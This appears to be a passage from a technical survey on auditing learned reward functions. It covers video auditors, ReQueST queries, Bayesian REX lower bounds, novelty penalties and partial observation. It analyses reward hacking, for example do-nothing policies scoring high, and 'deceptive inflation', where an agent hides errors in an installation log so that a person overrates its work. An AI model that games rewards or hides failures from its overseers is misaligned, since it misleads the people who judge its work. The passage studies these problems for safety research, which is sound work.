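Kong and colleagues also tested the auditor on recorded videos from a real robot, with 60 sets of five attempts. The share of selected attempts that completed the task without collisions or other faults rose from 58% to 70%. In one set, the reward model gave 0.83 to an attempt at pushing a block and 0.62 to the existing attempt. The auditor gave the higher-scoring attempt a risk of 0.72 and rejected it. Both attempts moved the block over the line, but the rejected one hit an obstacle on the way.

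An auditor can learn only from the kinds of error in its training data. If a reward model is confidently wrong about a new kind of behaviour, its predictions may look normal and the auditor may approve them. Policy optimisation makes this more likely because it keeps changing the policy's behaviour. The experiments did not test this, since the policies imitated selected examples and were never trained to pass the auditor's checks. Kong and colleagues leave open how much new execution data the auditor would need after such a change.

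### Separating reward errors from video errors

When a reward model scores a predicted video, a high score can come from a faulty reward or from a video that shows something that would not happen. A recording of the same actions separates the two:

$$\hat G(\text{predicted})-G=\big[\hat G(\text{predicted})-\hat G(\text{recorded})\big]+\big[\hat G(\text{recorded})-G\big]$$

Suppose the reward model predicts a return of 5 from the predicted video and 3 from the recording, and the true return is 2. The predicted video then accounts for 2 of the 3 points of overprediction, and the reward model for the other 1. Developers can calculate the predicted video's share without knowing the true return, as long as they have a recording.

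In the robot-arm experiment, a reward model that saw predicted videos chose the best of the five sequences 33% of the time, compared with 30% for one that saw only the first image and the planned actions, and 51% for one that saw recorded videos. The predicted videos therefore lost much of the useful information, but even with recorded videos, the reward model chose wrongly about half the time. The comparison is approximate because Kong and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each kind of input.

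Liu and Tang kept the reward reader fixed when they replaced predicted game frames with real ones, which separates the reader's errors more cleanly from errors in the predicted frames. For one world model in the game Freeway, replacing every frame removed 86% of the error in the return. Most of the remaining 14% must come from the reader, since its inputs were now real frames.

Most of the return error arose in the steps around rewards, but judging the videos by eye would not have located those steps, because their frames were typically as accurate, pixel by pixel, as the others. A missing paddle contact, for example, can change the return while altering only a few pixels. When Liu and Tang replaced the steps with the largest pixel errors, they removed a median of 15% of the return error, slightly less than when they replaced random steps.

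Most missing rewards were absent from the predicted video rather than shown a few steps early or late. In Freeway, another model reproduced 9% of rewards at the right step and 15% within eight steps of it. A diffusion model, which generates frames by gradually removing noise, reproduced 94% at the right step and cut the average return error from 0.60 to 0.15.

These errors also affected decisions. Liu and Tang ranked eight plans from each of 150 game states by predicted return. Across seven combinations of game and world model, replacing the steps around rewards cut the median regret of the top-ranked plan from 0.57 to 0.14, on a scale where 0 means choosing the best plan.

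The diagnosis still depends on the reader. In Boxing, one world model's error seemed to come mainly from steps without true reward, but when Liu and Tang replaced their reader with that model's own reward predictor, most of the error came from steps with true reward. They had required their reader to detect rewards accurately in real frames, which can only be checked with some known rewards.

### Asking about behaviour that nobody has recorded

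If people can supply labels but nobody can measure true returns, the choice of what to show them becomes important. The optimistic query rule for reward trees can choose only among recorded trajectories. *ReQueST*, a method that Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, developed, creates new ones. It first learns from recorded behaviour how the environment responds to actions. It then searches for a hypothetical trajectory τ that maximises

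$$J(\tau)+\lambda\log p(\tau)$$

Here J measures how useful a label would be, p is the trajectory's probability under the learned model of the environment, and λ sets how realistic the trajectory must be. The method uses four versions of J, which search for

- trajectories on which several reward networks disagree,
- trajectories with a high predicted return, which may expose misplaced reward,
- trajectories with a low predicted return, which provide examples of unsafe behaviour, and
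- trajectories unlike those that already have labels.

Reddy and colleagues tested this in a square area with a goal and a trap. During training, the agent started in the lower left corner and rarely came near the trap. In the test, it started in the upper right corner and had to get round the trap. A simulated user labelled each position as good, neutral or unsafe.

The first demonstrations passed through neutral positions in the lower left and reached good ones farther up and to the right. The learned reward continued this pattern beyond the goal, so the first trajectories with a high predicted return ended in the upper right corner. After the user labelled them neutral, later trajectories ended inside the goal. These queries revealed a misplaced reward before any agent had acted on it.

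By the end, the learned reward identified every unsafe position, and the agent never entered the trap. Two comparison methods could query only positions that an agent had reached in training. Their learned rewards identified none of the unsafe positions, and their agents ended up in the trap 75% of the time.

The test strongly favoured *ReQueST*, because the comparison methods had almost no chance to learn about the trap. When the agent started from the same corner in training and in the test, *ReQueST* did no better than the comparison methods and sometimes did worse. Leaving out the queries with a high predicted return did not harm the final reward in this task, but leaving out the queries on which the networks disagreed did. In a racing game, the queries with a low predicted return mattered most because they supplied examples of driving off the road.

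Making queries less realistic can help or hurt. In the square area, each query could jump from the start to any position, which made it easy to ask about the trap. In the racing game, the method worked best when the queries followed the learned model of the car and track exactly. Less realistic videos would also be harder for a person to judge.

The method misses errors that its model of the environment can't represent. If all the recordings show a robot arm moving slowly, the model may never produce the fast spinning that the learned reward wrongly scored highly in Reacher. The method also needs correct labels. Reddy and colleagues used only simulated users with access to the true reward, and they note that people may be unable to evaluate long and complex behaviour, such as managing a public transport system.

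### Asking an expert to read the reward

An expert could also check a reward tree by reading its rules, without labelling any trajectories. Bewley and colleagues meant their aircraft-handling experiments to lead to this, but no pilot has yet tested it.

Asking pilots to read a learned reward function is an uncertain check. Bewley and colleagues argue that pilots recognise good handling when they see it but can't always explain why, which is the reason for learning a reward from them. A pilot who can't state the right rules may not recognise a wrong one. Checking rules is still easier than writing them from scratch, and Bewley and colleagues acknowledge that real expertise is probably partly explicit. A pilot might notice the missing distance test in the Chase tree but have no opinion on whether a threshold for closing speed is right.

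Experts could also look at how the trained agents behave. Bewley and colleagues plotted quantities such as altitude and pitch over time for 500 trajectories from each agent. In the landing task, the agent trained with the older kind of tree descended later and less smoothly than the others, which a pilot could notice without knowing any returns. Smaller faults are harder to see. In the formation-flying task, the best agent trained with the newer kind of tree looked almost identical to the best one trained with a neural network, although its true return was lower.

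Bewley and colleagues suggest learning a separate tree for each expert and comparing their rules. Differences between the trees could reveal individual biases, but the comparison would miss a mistake that all the experts share, because it would appear in every tree.

### Lower bounds without new labels

When no new labels are available, developers can still check how much the predicted return of a new policy varies among reward functions that fit the existing preferences. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) uses this variation to calculate a cautious estimate of a policy's return. Its method, *Bayesian REX*, is a version of T-REX that produces many reward functions instead of one.

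The method first trains a network that turns each game screen into 64 numbers, called features, and then freezes it. The reward for a state s is a weighted sum of these features, $w\cdot\phi(s)$, so the predicted return of a policy is

$$\hat G_w(\pi)=w\cdot\Phi_\pi$$

where $\Phi_\pi$ is the average total of each feature over the policy's runs. The algorithm repeatedly makes a small random change to the weights. It keeps any change that makes the recorded preferences more likely under the Bradley–Terry model. If a change makes them less likely, it keeps the change with a probability equal to the ratio of the new likelihood to the old one. Over many steps, reward functions that fit the preferences well appear most often.

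The lower bound is the 5th percentile of the policy's predicted returns under all these reward functions. Calculating it takes little computation because $\Phi_\pi$ is the same for all of them. With 66 preferences, one for each pair of 12 demonstrations, a laptop generated 100,000 reward functions in about five minutes. An older Bayesian method would have needed more than ten hours of policy training to generate a single reward function.

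A small example shows why the lower bound can expose reward hacking. Suppose three demonstrations in a shooting game have 5 hits in 300 steps, 10 in 500 and 20 in 1,000. Better players survive longer, so the preferences don't show whether survival itself is good. Three reward functions all give 1 point per hit and rank the demonstrations correctly, but they treat survival differently.

| Reward per step survived | 20 hits in 1,000 steps | No hits in 100,000 steps |
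|---|---|---|
| +0.01 | 30 | 1,000 |
| +0.005 | 25 | 500 |
| −0.01 | 10 | −1,000 |
| **Average** | 21.7 | 166.7 |
| **Lowest** | 10 | −1,000 |

A policy that survives without hitting anything has a higher average return but a much lower worst-case return. A small disagreement about the value of each step adds up over a long run.

Brown and colleagues found the same pattern in Atari games. They compared ordinary policies at several stages of training with one that did nothing. In Breakout, they also included a policy trained on the most probable learned reward.

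| Game and policy | Mean predicted return | Lower bound | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider, weakest ordinary policy | 17.1 | 7.9 | 481 |
| Beam Rider, strongest ordinary policy | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,587 |
| Beam Rider, does nothing | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 |
| Breakout, weakest ordinary policy | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Breakout, strongest ordinary policy | 13.9 | 6.2 | 41 |
| Breakout, does nothing | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0 |
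| Breakout, trained on the learned reward | 98.2 | −370.2 | 401 |

In Beam Rider, the policy that did nothing had the highest mean predicted return, but its lower bound was clearly the worst. In Breakout, the lower bound wrongly ranked the policy that did nothing above the weakest ordinary policy, and ranked the best policy last. The best demonstration in Breakout had scored only 32, so no preference showed whether it was good to hit the upper rows of bricks. The best policy's low bound correctly reflected this uncertainty, but anyone who used the bound to reject policies would have rejected that policy first.

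Brown and colleagues corrected both mistakes by adding two trajectories, one from the best policy, ranked above all the demonstrations, and one from the do-nothing policy, ranked below them. The best policy's lower bound rose to 289.1, and the do-nothing policy's fell to −13.5. A low bound is therefore a good reason to request a label before rejecting a policy.

An earlier version of the experiment shows how much the result can depend on details. Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences*, also tested a policy that did nothing in Breakout. The policy had a mean predicted return of 6,256 and a lower bound of −134.9, below every other policy in the comparison. Its runs lasted 99,994 steps, compared with 7,000 in the later experiment, and the features also differed. Brown and Niekum found the predictions less useful for ranking policies in some other games,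 possibly because the features fitted the demonstrations too closely.

The method could use warning signs other than run length. In another Beam Rider test, Brown and colleagues recorded four human runs of exactly 1,000 steps. In one, the player moved and fired but tried not to hit any enemies. That run's lower bound was 2.4, compared with 4.5 for a poor player who was trying to do well and 5.8 for a good player, which matches the order of their true scores. The bounds are useful only for comparison. In Enduro, even the good player's lower bound was −113.2, while the true score was 177.

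The lower bound can't reveal an error that all the sampled reward functions share. If their only feature were the signed difference that caused the reward error in Feeding, they would all reward moving the spoon behind the patient's head, and the bound would make this look safe. The 95% confidence level also assumes that the features can represent the true reward and that the judge follows the Bradley–Terry model.

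### Lowering scores on unfamiliar behaviour

A simpler precaution is to lower the score of anything that differs greatly from the labelled data:

$$\hat R_{\text{cautious}}(x)=\hat R(x)-\lambda\,n(x)$$

Here n(x) measures how unfamiliar an answer or trajectory x is, and λ sets the size of the penalty. In the chatbot example, the learned reward was 1 for a clear refusal and 1.1 for the harmful answer. If their novelty scores are 0 and 0.8 and λ is 0.5, the harmful answer's reward falls to 0.7, while the refusal's stays at 1. Unlike the lower bound, the penalty works even if every reward model makes the same mistake about the unusual answer.

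The penalty does not address errors on familiar behaviour, such as sycophantic answers that are common in the labelled data. It also lowers the score of good behaviour that is new, such as Breakout play that reaches bricks no demonstrator reached.

The result depends on how the developers measure novelty. In an experiment with handwritten digits, Reddy and colleagues used distance in a network's internal representation to find unfamiliar images. After a while, the search kept producing images that were far from the labelled ones by this measure but looked like the same digits. The reverse mistake, where a harmful change barely affects the measure, would be more dangerous. Optimisation can also exploit the penalty, which apparently happened when Tien and colleagues added a similar one to their robot tasks.

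### When people see only part of what happened

All these methods treat the human judgement, or the outcome it stands in for, as correct. But a person may judge a trajectory from a camera image, a log or a final report that leaves out something important. In one of Kong and colleagues' real-robot tasks, the robot had to place exactly one cup on a platform. A robot that handles two cups breaks this instruction even if the final image looks almost right, so a person who saw only that image could prefer the wrong attempt.

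Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this problem mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. Let G be the true return of a trajectory and $G_{\text{obs}}$ the return that a person expects after seeing only part of it. The two kinds of error are

$$E^+=\max(0,\;G_{\text{obs}}-G)\qquad E^-=\max(0,\;G-G_{\text{obs}})$$

A person can overestimate or underestimate a policy's return. *Deceptive inflation* occurs when a policy has a higher average overestimation than a reference policy and looks at least as good to the person. *Overjustification* occurs when a policy has both less underestimation and a lower true return than the reference policy. Neither definition requires intent to deceive.

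Suppose an agent installs a program and a person sees only the log. The installation works 70% of the time. A working program is worth 10, a known failure is worth 0, and a hidden failure is worth −5 because the person then relies on the program. If the log shows no errors, the person believes the program has a 90% chance of working and so expects a return of 8.5. The agent can also produce a detailed log, which reduces the return by 0.5 but shows for certain whether the program works.

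| Policy | True return | Return the person expects | Overestimation | Underestimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary log | 7.0 | 5.95 | 0 | 1.05 |
| Errors hidden | 5.5 | 8.5 | 4.05 | 1.05 |
| Detailed log | 6.5 | 6.5 | 0 | 0 |

The ordinary log has the highest true return, but the other two policies look better to the person. Compared with the ordinary log, hiding errors is deceptive inflation and the detailed log is overjustification. A reward learned perfectly from this person's preferences would train the agent to hide errors.

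Lang and colleagues proved that one of these two problems must occur whenever the policy that looks best to the person is not truly the best. The proof follows from an identity that holds for every policy π:

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)-J(\pi)=\bar E^+(\pi)-\bar E^-(\pi)$$

J is the average true return, $J_{\text{obs}}$ is the average return that the person expects, and the bars mark averages over the policy's trajectories. The policy that looks best has a $J_{\text{obs}}$ at least as high as that of the truly best policy, but a lower J, so its $J_{\text{obs}} - J$ is larger. It must therefore have higher overestimation, lower underestimation, or both. The result assumes that the trajectory fully determines what the person sees.

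Held-out preferences can't reveal this error, because the same person judged them from the same kind of log. More labels, agreement between reward models and a readable tree don't help either if they all reproduce the person's mistaken belief. Lang and colleagues also considered a learner that knows exactly what the person can see. The preferences then sometimes determine the true return of every trajectory up to a constant, but sometimes leave several return functions possible. For example, if a working program and a hidden failure always produce the same log, the labels can reveal only an average of their values, and someone has to run the program to find out more.
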